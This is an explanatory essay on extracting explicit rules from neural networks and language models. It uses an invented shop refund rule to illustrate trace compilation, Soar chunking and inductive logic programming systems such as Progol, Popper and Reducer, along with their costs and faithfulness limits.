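# Extracting rules from learned reasoning systems and retiring the rules that cause harm

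## What a rule is, and why one is taken from a slower reasoner

Rule extraction turns the behaviour of a trained model into explicit rules. A rule is a reusable statement that a certain conclusion or action follows under certain conditions. The model a rule is extracted from is called its source. The source may be a neural network, which computes its answer through layers of learned numerical weights, or a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text that can work through a problem in writing before it answers. Both are learned reasoning systems, which work out an answer afresh for each case.

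*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for such networks to 1988. It describes a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival as people again wanted to know how networks reach their answers. Language models have added a financial motive, because a company that asks a model the same kind of question thousands of times a day would like to pay for the reasoning once. But an extracted rule can be wrong, and a wrong rule repeats its mistake on every matching case until somebody notices. The subject therefore includes retiring rules, which means taking them out of use while keeping their records.

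### Conditions and a conclusion

The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* gives the basic form as IF condition THEN prediction. In its example, IF a house is bigger than 100 square metres AND has a garden, THEN its value is high. Two numbers describe how useful such a rule is. Coverage is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions, and accuracy, as the chapter defines it, is the share of those cases that the rule predicts correctly. A rule predicting high value for big, well-located houses has 10% coverage and 85% accuracy if 100 of 1,000 houses are big and well located and 85 of those 100 have a high value. Adding a condition usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage.

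The running example is an invented refund desk. A shop uses a language model to decide 1,000 refund requests, and the model takes 4 seconds per request, or about 67 minutes in total. The shop records three features of each request: `days` (days since purchase), `opened` (whether the customer has opened the item) and `defective` (whether the item is faulty). Somebody extracts a rule, R, from the model's decisions: refuse the refund if the customer has opened the item and bought it more than 30 days ago. R does not use `defective`.

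### The same rule in three forms

As a logical clause, R looks like this:

```
refuse(A) :- opened(A), days(A, D), D > 30.
```

As code, in the programming language Python:

```
def rule_r(request):
    if request.opened and request.days > 30:
        return "refuse"
    return None
```

And as a written instruction: "Refuse the refund if the customer has opened the item and bought it more than 30 days ago."

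The clause and the code are symbolic rules, meaning that a program can execute them without consulting a model. Their terms must be exact, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether a torn outer box counts as opened, and somebody has to fill in the field. Code can also query a database or retry a failed step, which a simple clause cannot, but it takes longer to read. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that workflow code written by a language model averaged 23.8 on a standard count of independent paths through a program, compared with 8 for code written by humans.

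A model that reads the written instruction can still use its own judgment about the torn box, but the shop must call a model for every request, and two calls may give different results. Much current work on agents (models that act through software tools) stores know-how in this form, as "skills", which are documents or scripts that an agent loads as guidance. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers and finds that they use the word for quite different things. People can inspect and edit both code skills, which run by themselves, and written lessons, which do not run. A packaged skill file runs only if its author has attached code to it. Some papers also use the word for small sets of trained weights, which run only inside a compatible model and which nobody can read or edit as text.

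Working systems often mix the forms. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of an insurer deciding whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of diabetes and weight-loss medicine. Their rule approves the claim if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body-mass index of at least 30 and earlier treatments have failed; otherwise it denies the claim. They write the rule first as an IF-THEN specification and then as equivalent Python code. A language model reads the patient's chart and fills in the fields the rule uses. The code sends an implausible blood-sugar value to a human but accepts a wrong value if it is plausible, so the symbolic rule's decisions are only as reliable as those fields.

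### Just enough logic

The vocabulary comes from logic programming, and *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) sets it out in full. A predicate names a property or a relation, such as `opened` or `days`. A variable starts with a capital letter and stands for any object, so `A` in R is any request. An atom is a predicate with its arguments, such as `opened(A)`. The clause has a head to the left of `:-` and a body to the right. Commas in the body mean "and", and the head is true whenever everything in the body is true. A fact is a clause with no body and no variables, such as `opened(request17)`.

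Negation needs more care. Suppose the shop adds a second clause:

```
approve(A) :- request(A), not refuse(A).
```

The word `not` here stands for negation as failure, which means the program treats `refuse(A)` as false if it cannot prove it true. Suppose the item in request 17 was bought 45 days ago, and the record doesn't show whether it has been opened. The program cannot prove a refusal, so it approves the request. If a clerk then enters `opened(request17)`, the refusal follows from R and the program no longer approves the request. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new knowledge can undo an old conclusion. In a program made only of clauses like R, which don't use `not`, adding a fact or a clause can add conclusions but never remove them.

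Negation as failure relies on the closed world assumption, that whatever the program cannot prove is false. This is convenient because nobody has to list every false statement. It also means that the program treats an item nobody has checked the same as an item known to be unopened.

Several rules together form a rule set, and they can conflict. If the shop runs a promotion under which it approves any refund within 60 days, an opened item bought 45 days ago satisfies both the promotion and R. A decision list resolves such conflicts by applying the first rule that matches, while an unordered decision set uses some form of voting. A default rule at the end covers the cases that no other rule does. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a system in which a language model writes rules for sorting and labelling text, gives each rule a priority and breaks ties by how often the rule was right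 on examples held back from learning. It discounts results based on few examples, so a rule that was right on 2 out of 2 does not outrank one that was right on 95 out of 100.

When rules are ordered, one cannot always judge or remove a rule without looking at its neighbours. *Decision Rules* describes a list whose first rule assigns a high value to big houses in good locations and whose second assigns a middling value to houses in good locations. The algorithm learned the second rule after setting aside the houses that the first one covers, so the second rule alone would undervalue every big house in a good location.

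### What the shop buys and what it gives up

The financial case is simple arithmetic. *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a paper on automating tasks in a web browser, puts it in two formulas. Let a task have *N* steps, let the system run it *M* times, let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the amount of text the model reads at step *i*, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), and let *C<sub>t</sub>* be the price per token. Calling the model every time costs

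*M* × (*S*<sub>1</sub> + … + *S<sub>N</sub>*) × *C<sub>t</sub>*,

which doubles when *M* doubles. Calling it once, to write a script, costs

*S*<sub>compile</sub> × *C<sub>t</sub>* + *C*<sub>exec</sub>,

where *C*<sub>exec</sub> is ordinary computing. There is no *M* in the second formula because the paper treats ordinary computing as negligible beside the model's fees. The formula also assumes that nobody ever has to compile the script again.

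Trooskens and colleagues (five of the nine work at the company XY.AI Labs) measured the difference on 400 tasks that required picking the right software function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens once, while each direct call to the model took 552, so the code uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 cases. The code ran in a median of 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2,004 for the model. The 17-case figure counts only tokens, not the hours spent writing the specification. Of the 400 compilations, 16 produced wrong outputs, which the team's checks caught before deployment. In Kovács and colleagues' test on court decisions, the rules took about 12 minutes to learn and then 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1,500 for the model.

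A rule also gives the same answer to the same input every time. The compiled code did so in 100% of Trooskens and colleagues' repetitions, compared with 95% for the model, even with its deliberate randomness switched off. Engineers can make a model's answers repeatable too, but this can slow its responses. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, had a median response time of 4.64 seconds under a load of 12 requests per second, compared with 2.15 seconds in the ordinary mode. The paper's own method reduced the median to 2.21 seconds when only 2% of the requests needed repeatable answers.

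It is easier to make a model's answers repeatable than to make them inspectable. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes rules for assessing company founders, and the rules then run as Python functions. The model cost is the same for 1,000 founders as for 100,000. If a function gives an odd result, a person can open it, change a line and run it again, but a model's answer has no line to change, even when it is repeatable.

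But a rule leaves out facts that may matter. Suppose a customer writes that she spent the month after the purchase in hospital. The model can take that into account, but R has no field for it and refuses her like anyone else with an opened item and a late request. The same problem arises in law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws whose content is set before people act (rules) from laws whose content is set afterwards (standards). "No refunds on opened items after 30 days" is a rule in this sense, and "refunds where reasonable" is a standard. The paper discusses how rules, relative to standards, are over- and underinclusive, meaning that they cover some cases their purpose would spare and miss others it would cover.

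How much the loss matters depends on the inputs. Trooskens and colleagues also tested 5,680 invoices with poor scans and layouts from hundreds of vendors. Fixed text patterns, used without a model, extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% for the model. They did worst on currency amounts (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%). Better patterns might have narrowed the gap, though probably not for names, which have no fixed shape. When the team kept the workflow in code but let it call the model to read each field, accuracy returned to 80.0%. The median time rose from 0.6 to 2,695 milliseconds, which removed most of the speed advantage but was still less than half the 6,339 milliseconds needed to use the model directly.

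Rules can also fail more mildly, by giving no answer. In one of Kovács and colleagues' tests, 126 rules covered 62.5% of 200 customer queries to a bank, with a precision of 97.6%, close to the model's 98.0%. The remaining queries could go to the model. The hospital case is worse because R's conditions hold, so nothing signals that the case should go back to the model.

### Why not train a smaller model?

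A slow model can be made faster without extracting rules. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", typically by minimising the student's error on the task plus a weighted penalty for departing from the teacher's guidance. The student is fast, and it may copy the teacher's handling of odd cases better than any short rule could. But its behaviour is still encoded in weights, so if a distilled refund model wrongly refuses refunds, the shop cannot identify the condition responsible and usually has to train the model further. Kovács and colleagues call their method a symbolic alternative to distillation.

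*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) keeps the teacher and replaces the student with a program. For 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or playing Pong, a language model wrote a program and revised it based on how it performed. Under the standard learning procedure, the best set of programs took 23 hours to build and 96 seconds to run through the whole test on an ordinary processor. It scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.656 for PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error. With a different model, keeping the best of five parallel runs on each task raised the score to 0.746, but building took 400 hours.

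They argue further that a program can beat its own teacher where time matters. Write *C* for how well a system decides when it has all the time it wants, and Λ for what delay costs it. The teacher's lead in practice is then

[*C*(teacher) − *C*(program)] − [Λ(teacher) − Λ(program)],

which turns negative once the teacher's slowness costs more than its better judgement gains. The experiments do not include the teacher playing move by move, so for these tasks the claim remains an argument. At a refund desk, where a customer hardly notices 4 seconds, the second bracket is close to zero and the program has to win on cost or legibility instead.

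### Four routes to a rule, and three questions about it

The shop could have obtained R in four ways:

- It could take a trace, the recorded steps by which the model reached one decision, and compile it into a general rule that skips the steps.
- It could collect past requests with their outcomes and have an algorithm search for rules that fit them.
- If the source is a neural network, it could probe the network's responses or examine its internal units, and write down rules that reproduce what it does.
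- It could ask a language model to write the rule outright, as code or as an instruction.

However R came about, the shop needs to know how faithful it is, meaning how often it gives the answer the source would have given. The shop also needs to know whether R does harm, because even a perfectly faithful rule copies the source's mistakes. If R does harm, the shop has to decide whether to retire it or whether changing its conditions would be enough.

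## Rules compiled from a chain of reasoning

A trace is the recorded steps of one decision. Compiling it means finding the facts the decision depended on, working out how far they could vary without changing the decision, and storing the result as a rule. Researchers developed this technique in the 1980s for programs that reason by formal proof, and called it explanation-based generalisation or explanation-based learning. Such a program needs only one case to produce a rule, because the proof for that case also justifies the rule. Language models also write out steps before they answer, so one might try to compile those steps in the same way.

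### One case and its proof

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out the standard version. The program needs four inputs:

- a goal concept, which defines what the program should learn to recognise
- a training example, which is one case of that concept
- a domain theory, meaning the rules and facts from which the program can prove that the example fits the definition
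- an operationality criterion, which limits the terms that the finished rule may use, usually to features that are cheap to look up

Without an operationality criterion, the original definition would already count as a finished rule and there would be nothing to learn.

Their first example is about stacking. By definition, one object can safely go on top of another if the lower one is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The training example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on a blue end table. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.

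The program first proves that this box is safe on this table. The box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The proof uses the box's volume, the box's density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It doesn't use the colours or the owners, so the program drops them.

The program then works backwards from the conclusion, checking at each step what must hold for that step to go through with other objects. Safety needs the upper object to be lighter, which needs two weights with the first below the second. The first weight comes from volume and density, and the second is 5 because the lower object is an end table. Written as a clause, the result is:

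```
safe_to_stack(X, Y) :-
    volume(X, V), density(X, D), V * D < 5,
    isa(Y, endtable).
```

This backward pass is called goal regression. Some earlier programs just replaced the constants in a proof with variables, but Mitchell and colleagues show that this isn't always enough. Here regression had to multiply volume by density and keep the number 5, which comes from the default for end tables. A program that looked for features common to many examples would have had to try a vast number of simpler combinations before it reached that product.

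### What the rule inherits from the theory

The stacking rule is deduced from the domain theory, so it is only as sound as that theory. If an end table actually weighs 2, the rule will wrongly classify a box that weighs 4 as safe to stack on it, and so will the slow proof if it has only the default weight to use. But if the table's volume and density have been recorded, the theory yields two weights for it, 5 by default and 2 by calculation. The slow reasoner could then use the correct weight, but the compiled rule can use only the default.

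A compiled rule can make a system faster, but in one sense it adds no knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues accept that their method only draws out what its theory already implies, but note that this can still be hard. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best strategy, but someone who has just learned them still has to do most of the work of finding it. The speed gain is also uncertain. In *Explanation-Based Learning of Data-Oriented Parsing*, Sima'an repeats Minton's warning that applying learned knowledge can take more time than it saves.

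In principle, the program doesn't need an example, because everything in the rule is already in the theory. But a program that derived every possible rule for recognising cups would in effect be designing every possible cup, including ones that nobody will ever make. An example directs the program's effort to cases that actually occur.

However, a compiled rule covers only cases that the same proof would cover. The stacking proof relied on weight, so the rule has no condition about fragility and gives no answer about a heavy box on a sturdy table. DeJong and Mooney (1986) complain in *Explanation-Based Learning* that the method often generalises too little and leaves unimportant details of the example in the rule. This error is fairly harmless, since the slow reasoner can still handle whatever the rule misses.

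The need for a theory is a more serious restriction. Mitchell and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a strong enough theory for most real-world learning tasks. Nobody can prove from economic theory why a particular share doubled in a year. The rules of chess do determine whether an opening move is good, but the proof is far too long to carry out.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar is a general design for AI agents. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as a fixed set of building blocks for agents whose abilities approach those of humans. Soar's developers independently developed a learning mechanism called chunking, which *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) describes as "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalisation.

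A Soar agent acts by applying rules. When those rules don't settle what to do next, Soar opens a subgoal and works on the problem there. As soon as the subgoal produces a result for the level above, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it. It keeps the conditions that tested facts available at the upper level and stores them with the result as a new rule, called a chunk. The next time those conditions hold, the chunk produces the result in one step. According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, one chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings.

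How general the chunk is depends on how much the trace records. Older versions of Soar recorded the values that the rules matched, but not the rules' variables and constraints. An agent doing column subtraction would learn a rule for a column with 0 on top and 7 below, and need more rules for other digits. Version 9.6 also records the variables and constraints, so the agent can learn a rule that covers any column whose top digit is smaller than its bottom digit. The agent learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 and 8 in version 9.6.

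The Soar manual also defines a compiled rule, or chunk, as correct if it produces exactly the results that the original reasoning would have produced without it. A chunk is over-general if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have occurred. A correct chunk can still be wrong about the world, because it reproduces any errors in the original reasoning.

### How the refund rule lost a condition

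Suppose the refund model decides request 17, for an opened item bought 45 days ago. It writes that the return is late because the limit is 30 days, that the shop can't sell an opened item as new, and that the shop refuses late returns it can't sell as new. Somebody turns these steps into clauses:

```
refuse(A) :- late(A), unsellable(A).
late(A) :- days(A, D), D > 30.
unsellable(A) :- opened(A).
```

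Regression starts from `refuse(A)`. It replaces `late(A)` with `days(A, D), D > 30` and `unsellable(A)` with `opened(A)`, which gives R. If regression had kept the number 45, the rule would apply only to items bought exactly 45 days ago. If regression had turned 45 into a variable and dropped the limit, the rule would refuse every opened item.

Now suppose the shop also refunds faulty items at any time. The model has this policy in its instructions and applies it whenever a customer mentions a fault. The customer in request 17 didn't mention a fault, so the model's trace contains no step that checks for one. Request 18 is for an item of the same age, also opened, but with a dead screen. The model approves the refund, but R refuses it.

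The model decided both requests correctly, and the regression made no mistake with the clauses it had. The fault is in the first clause, which should have read:

```
refuse(A) :- late(A), unsellable(A), not defective(A).
```

Compiling this version gives R with `not defective(A)` at the end. Even that rule relies on somebody filling in the field, because negation as failure treats an unchecked item as not defective.

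Almost every decision depends on absences like this one. Request 17 also involved no product recall, promotion or hospital stay. A reasoner who considers each case afresh can ignore these possibilities until one comes up, but R leaves them out even then.

DeJong and Mooney give the example of a cup with a suitcase handle, which looks like a small pail. An earlier program by Winston and colleagues had worked out, by analogy with suitcases, that a handle makes a cup liftable, so it would accept the pail as a cup. But it is hard to drink from the pail while holding it, because the hand is in the way. The program's definition of a cup didn't mention drinking, and they argue that adding this condition wouldn't be enough. A suitcase handle doesn't interfere with a suitcase's other uses, but nothing would make the program check whether it interferes with a cup's.

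A reasoner could in principle check every such interaction, but they reject this because it would spend vast amounts of time proving that unlikely interactions don't occur. The omissions that make the rule over-general therefore also made the original reasoning practical. They propose keeping the reasoning quick and, when a rule fails, going back through its proof to find the part responsible. At the time, they knew of no system that did this.

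A chunk can also omit a check that the original reasoning made. Inside a subgoal, a Soar rule may test that some fact is absent. If the fact belongs to the upper level, the chunk can include the test. If the fact would have arisen only within the subgoal, Soar has no practical way to work out which upper-level conditions kept it from arising, so it leaves the test out. Users can make Soar reject every chunk whose reasoning involved a test omitted for this reason. By default Soar accepts these chunks, because the omitted tests are often safe to ignore and because rejecting the chunks would stop all learning in some agents.

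The order in which a reasoner considers its options can also imply that earlier options were unavailable, and a compiled rule may lose that condition. Suppose a clerk offers store credit only after ruling out a repair and an exchange. A rule compiled from the final step may omit those checks and offer credit to everybody. Soar can include the reasons for preferring one option over another in a chunk's conditions, but this setting is off by default.

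### Compiling a language model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning looks like a trace because it contains facts, intermediate conclusions and a final decision. Somebody can turn it into clauses, as with request 17. The compiled rule would be as trustworthy as one compiled from a proof only if the reasoning listed every fact the answer depended on and every step were valid.

Soar nearly meets the first requirement because it builds the trace itself from the rules that fired. A language model writes its reasoning as text, then computes its answer from both that text and the customer's whole message. A fact can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning might include the 45 days when the customer's rude tone determined the decision. It might also include a fact that didn't affect the answer, which would make the compiled rule too narrow.

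The Soar manual describes two situations in which even a detailed trace can't support a reliable rule, and both are normal for language models. One is when the reasoning included a random choice between options. Soar doesn't store a chunk in that case, because the reasoning could have gone another way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Trooskens and colleagues found that switching that randomness off does not make the answers fully repeatable.

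The other is memory. When a Soar agent recalls a fact from long-term memory, the trace doesn't show why the memory returned that fact and not another, so a later search might return a different one. A language model stores much of its knowledge in its weights, and its written reasoning doesn't show why it recalled one piece of knowledge and not another.

The shop can test whether the reasoning lists the facts that matter. It could run request 17 through the model 20 times unchanged, and 20 times with an added sentence about a dead screen. If the refusals fall from 20 to 0, the answer depends on the absence of a fault, even if the original reasoning didn't mention one. It could also change 45 days to 20. If the model still refuses, the step about lateness was not needed for the refusal. But the shop can only vary facts that somebody has thought of, and ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024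 versions of one request.

The reasoning in request 17 fails the second requirement. "The shop refuses late returns it can't sell as new" leads to the right answer in this case, but it is false in general because of the policy on faults. In Mitchell and colleagues' method, each step applies a rule that was already in the domain theory. A language model supplies such rules as it reasons, and compiling its reasoning treats each rule as generally true, even though a correct final answer is no evidence that it is.

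A shop can recover the guarantee if it has written its refund policy as clauses. DeJong and Mooney distinguish programs that find their own proofs from programs that observe an expert and then justify each action from their own domain theory. The expert's behaviour greatly reduces the search for a proof. A language model's reasoning could take the place of the expert's behaviour. A program would try to prove each step from the written policy, and it would reject "the shop refuses late returns it can't sell as new" because the policy has an exception for faults. The resulting rule would be as sound as the written policy, however the model actually reached its answer. This doesn't help with cases for which nobody has written a policy, such as the torn boxes and hospital stays, which are a large part of the reason for using a language model.

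### What examples can guarantee

People who can't check a solver's reasoning steps can still compare its answers with a teacher's. In *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, Tadepalli and Natarajan work out when comparing answers is enough. They start with a problem solver that could find every answer by brute force but would usually take far too long. A teacher solves randomly chosen problems and shows the learner each problem with its solution. The learner must then produce a fast solver that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it differs from the teacher on at most a share ε of problems, not counting those the teacher can't solve.

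Let |*F*| be the number of candidate solvers the learner is choosing between. Their first theorem implies that the learner can pick any candidate that agrees with the teacher on

*m* = (1/ε) × (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ))

examples. The reasoning is short. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of problems agrees with *m* random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. The chance that any bad candidate survives is then at most |*F*| × e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>, and setting this equal to δ gives the formula. With about a million candidates (2<sup>20</sup>) and both ε and δ at 0.05, the learner needs 338 examples.

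The theorem requires every candidate to be fast, at least one to match the teacher exactly, and the learner to be able to find a consistent one in reasonable time. Future problems must also come from the same mix as the examples. Tadepalli and Natarajan count a candidate as "fast" only if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas that of brute force may grow exponentially. Saving a fixed 4 seconds per refund wouldn't qualify. But the operators, the basic steps that a solver can take, may be procedures that the learner can run without seeing how they work, so this kind of guarantee doesn't depend on a readable proof.

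For a single rule already written, |*F*| is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the formula gives a sample size of only 60. The shop could compare R with the model on 60 random requests. If they never differ, the shop can be 95% confident that they differ on no more than 5% of requests, provided that the model's answers are stable. Requests on which R gives no answer count as agreement, since they go to the model anyway.

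That guarantee is weak where R fails. Suppose 20% of requests are for opened items bought more than 30 days ago, and one in twenty of those items is faulty. R then wrongly refuses 1% of all requests. If the shop checked 60 random requests, it would have about a 55% chance (0.99<sup>60</sup>) of missing the problem. If it drew all 60 from requests that meet R's conditions, that chance would fall to about 5% (0.95<sup>60</sup>).

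The shop could also compile less. Sima'an does this for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The method searches a collection of sentences with their structure marked for sequences of word types that always form a grammatical unit, such as the one in "from Amsterdam to Utrecht". A fast partial parser handles those sequences, and the full parser does the rest. In a pilot, this substantially reduced the number of possible structures to consider, with little loss of coverage. At the refund desk, R would decide only the kinds of request that the model has always refused, and the model would decide the others. But "always" covers only past requests, so a kind of request with no faulty items in the records will look safe to leave to R until the first faulty item arrives.

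## Rules induced from examples: inductive logic programming

Compiling a rule requires trusted reasoning steps. A team that doesn't trust the model's written reasoning can ignore it, collect the model's decisions and search for logical clauses that reproduce them. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that does this. Stephen Muggleton named the field in 1990, but its basic operation goes back to Gordon Plotkin's work around 1970.

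### The task

An ILP system starts from background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*<sup>+</sup> and negative examples *E*<sup>−</sup>. The background knowledge is a logic program that holds what the shop has recorded, such as `opened(request17)`. The examples are facts such as `refuse(request17)`, which the learned rules should imply if they are positive and should not imply if they are negative. The system looks for a hypothesis *H*, which is a set of clauses, such that

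*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*<sup>+</sup>, and

*B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*<sup>−</sup>.

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so the first line requires every positive example to follow from the background knowledge and the hypothesis together. Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas call the first condition completeness and the second consistency in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*.

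This definition allows the labels to come from any source. If a manager has checked which refunds were right, the system learns rules about the shop's policy. To extract rules from the model, the shop uses the model's decisions as labels, so requests the model refused become positive examples and requests it approved become negative ones. The hypothesis then approximates the model, including its mistakes.

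The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works equally well on a neural network that writes no reasoning. The shop can also make up a request and have the model label it in 4 seconds.

Suppose the model has decided these six requests:

| Request | Days | Opened | Item | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 45 | yes | working | refuse |
| 18 | 45 | yes | defective | approve |
| 19 | 60 | yes | working | refuse |
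| 20 | 10 | yes | working | approve |
| 21 | 50 | no | working | approve |
| 22 | 90 | yes | working | refuse |

The clauses in this section don't use `not`, so the background knowledge has a separate predicate `working` for items that a clerk has tested and found to work.

### Generalising from two examples

Plotkin's operation, the least general generalisation, takes two clauses and finds the most specific clause that covers both. Requests 17 and 19 can be written out like this:

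```
refuse(request17) :- opened(request17), days(request17, 45), working(request17).
refuse(request19) :- opened(request19), days(request19, 60), working(request19).
```

The operation matches the atoms and keeps whatever is the same in both. Where two terms differ, it puts in a variable, and it uses the same variable whenever the same pair comes up again. The pair `request17` and `request19` becomes `A`, and the pair 45 and 60 becomes `D`:

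```
refuse(A) :- opened(A), days(A, D), working(A).
```

`D` can be any number, so this clause also refuses request 20, which is only 10 days old. Background knowledge can fix this. If `late` means more than 30 days and the program can derive `late(request17)` and `late(request19)`, the generalisation also keeps `late(A)` and no longer covers request 20. Golem, which Muggleton and Cao Feng built in 1990, uses this version of the operation. The operation can also produce clauses that are too narrow, because it keeps whatever the examples happen to share. If both customers paid by card, the clause will require a card payment until somebody adds an example of a refused customer who paid in cash.

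### Starting from one example

Muggleton's Progol (1995) needs only one positive example, *e*, to begin. It relies on the fact that background knowledge *B* and a hypothesis *H* entail *e* exactly when *B* and the negation of *e* entail the negation of *H*. Progol therefore adds the negation of *e* to *B* and collects the simple facts that follow. Negating the conjunction of these facts gives a single clause, the bottom clause, which is the most specific one worth considering. Any hypothesis that entails the bottom clause also explains the example. Muggleton called this method inverse entailment.

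With `opened`, `late`, `working` and `defective` as the permitted conditions, the bottom clause for request 17 is:

```
refuse(A) :- opened(A), late(A), working(A).
```

Progol then searches from general to specific, starting with a clause that has no conditions and adding only conditions from the bottom clause. The item in request 17 isn't defective, so Progol never adds `defective`, which leaves 8 of the 16 candidate clauses. It picks the clause that best compresses the examples, weighing how many it explains against its length and errors.

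Cropper and Cerna (2026), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, note that bottom clauses can take a lot of computation to build and that a learner may need one for every positive example. They add that systems that use bottom clauses struggle to learn recursive rules, which refer to themselves, and to invent new predicates.

### Learning from failures

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system that generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and, if the hypothesis fails, derives constraints that exclude other hypotheses from the search. A hypothesis fails if it misses a positive example or entails a negative one.

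The constraints work because generalizing a program without `not`, by adding a clause or dropping a condition, can only add conclusions, while specializing it, by adding a condition, can only remove them. So if a hypothesis misses a refusal, every more specific version misses it too, and if it refuses a request that the model approved, every more general version also refuses it.

The four permitted conditions allow 15 clauses with at least one condition. A search from short to long goes as follows:

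| Conditions tested | Refusals covered | Approvals wrongly covered | What the learner skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| `defective` | none | 18 | the 7 longer clauses that contain `defective` |
| `opened` | all three | 18, 20 | anything more general |
| `late` | all three | 18, 21 | anything more general |
| `working` | all three | 20, 21 | anything more general |
| `opened`, `late` | all three | 18 | anything more general |
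| `opened`, `working` | all three | 20 | anything more general |
| `late`, `working` | all three | 21 | anything more general |
| `opened`, `late`, `working` | all three | none | search ends |

The learner tests 8 clauses and skips 7. "Anything more general" includes programs with several clauses. For example, the clause that refuses opened items wrongly refuses request 18, so a program that also has a clause refusing late items will make the same mistake.

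Skipping seven clauses saves almost nothing, but the savings grow quickly with the number of possible clauses. With 30 permitted conditions and at most five per clause, there are 174,436 possible clauses. If a clause with a single condition covers no refusals, the learner can skip the 27,840 longer clauses that contain that condition.

The fifth clause in the table is R, the rule the shop got by compiling request 17. Request 18 is the only example that contradicts it. Without that request, the search would have stopped at R, which fits the other five perfectly and is shorter than the correct rule. Compilation lost the condition about faults because the model's reasoning didn't mention them, whereas induction loses it if the sample contains no faulty item.

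### Language bias, noise and short hypotheses

The learner could find the right clause because somebody had given it the right four conditions. A learner's language bias is the set of restrictions on what it may write, including the permitted predicates, the types of their arguments, and limits on the number of clauses, variables and conditions. A tight bias makes the search faster but may exclude every correct answer. Without `working` and `defective`, requests 17 and 18 look identical, so no hypothesis can refuse one and approve the other. A limit of two conditions per clause would also have ruled out any correct single clause.

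Noise can make the exact task impossible too. If the model answers the same request differently on two occasions, no rule fits both answers. Practical systems therefore look for the hypothesis with the lowest cost. Cropper and Cerna first minimise the number of errors, counting false positives (approvals that the rule would refuse) and false negatives (refusals that it misses). Among hypotheses with equally few errors they choose the one with the fewest literals, which here means the heads and conditions of all its clauses. A related system called MaxSynth adds everything together, as Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Generation*, explain:

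cost = size + false positives + false negatives.

On the six requests, R has 3 literals and 1 error, and the correct clause has 4 literals and no errors, so each totals 4. The empty program, which refuses nobody, has the lowest total, with no literals and 3 errors, because six examples are too few for any rule to remove more errors than it adds literals.

With ten copies of each request, the empty program scores 30, R scores 13 and the correct clause still scores 4, where lower is better. If every request has ten copies except number 18, which appears once, R and the correct clause tie at 4 again. Adding a condition that removes a single error therefore does not improve the score, whether the error comes from a random slip by the model or from the only faulty item in 51 requests. Ranking programs by errors first would favour the correct clause, but it would equally favour an extra condition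 that accommodates a slip.

### Ignoring pointless rules

Cropper and Cerna introduce Reducer, a system that extends Popper by detecting two kinds of clause that cannot belong to a best hypothesis.

A reducible clause has a condition that its other conditions already imply. "A is odd and A is an integer" is reducible because every odd number is an integer. At the refund desk, a clause that required an item to be more than 30 days old and more than 14 days old would be reducible.

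An indiscriminate clause has a condition that excludes no negative example. Suppose a clause requires a number to be odd and less than 10, and the negative examples are 1, 2 and 3. Being odd doesn't imply being less than 10, but all three negative examples are less than 10, so dropping that condition would let in no more of them.

Reducer discards a clause that has a redundant condition, together with all its specialisations. This is safe only if every variable in the redundant condition also appears elsewhere in the clause. Cropper and Cerna give the example of a clause requiring that X is a member of a list and that Y is a member of the same list. One condition is redundant, because X and Y could be the same element. But if the learner adds that X is greater than Y, it needs both. They also exempt clauses that take part in a recursive definition.

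They prove that Reducer returns an optimal hypothesis if one exists. The proof builds on Cropper and Morel's earlier result that Popper does so as long as its constraints never remove an optimal hypothesis. If a hypothesis contains a pointless clause, deleting the redundant condition adds no false positives or false negatives and makes the hypothesis one literal shorter. The original hypothesis therefore wasn't optimal, and Reducer can safely discard it.

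"Optimal" here means optimal for the examples the learner has. If request 18 is missing, `working` holds for both remaining approvals, so a clause with `working` as its only condition is indiscriminate. Reducer would then discard every longer clause that contains `working`, including the correct one. The theorem still holds, because R is optimal for those five requests.

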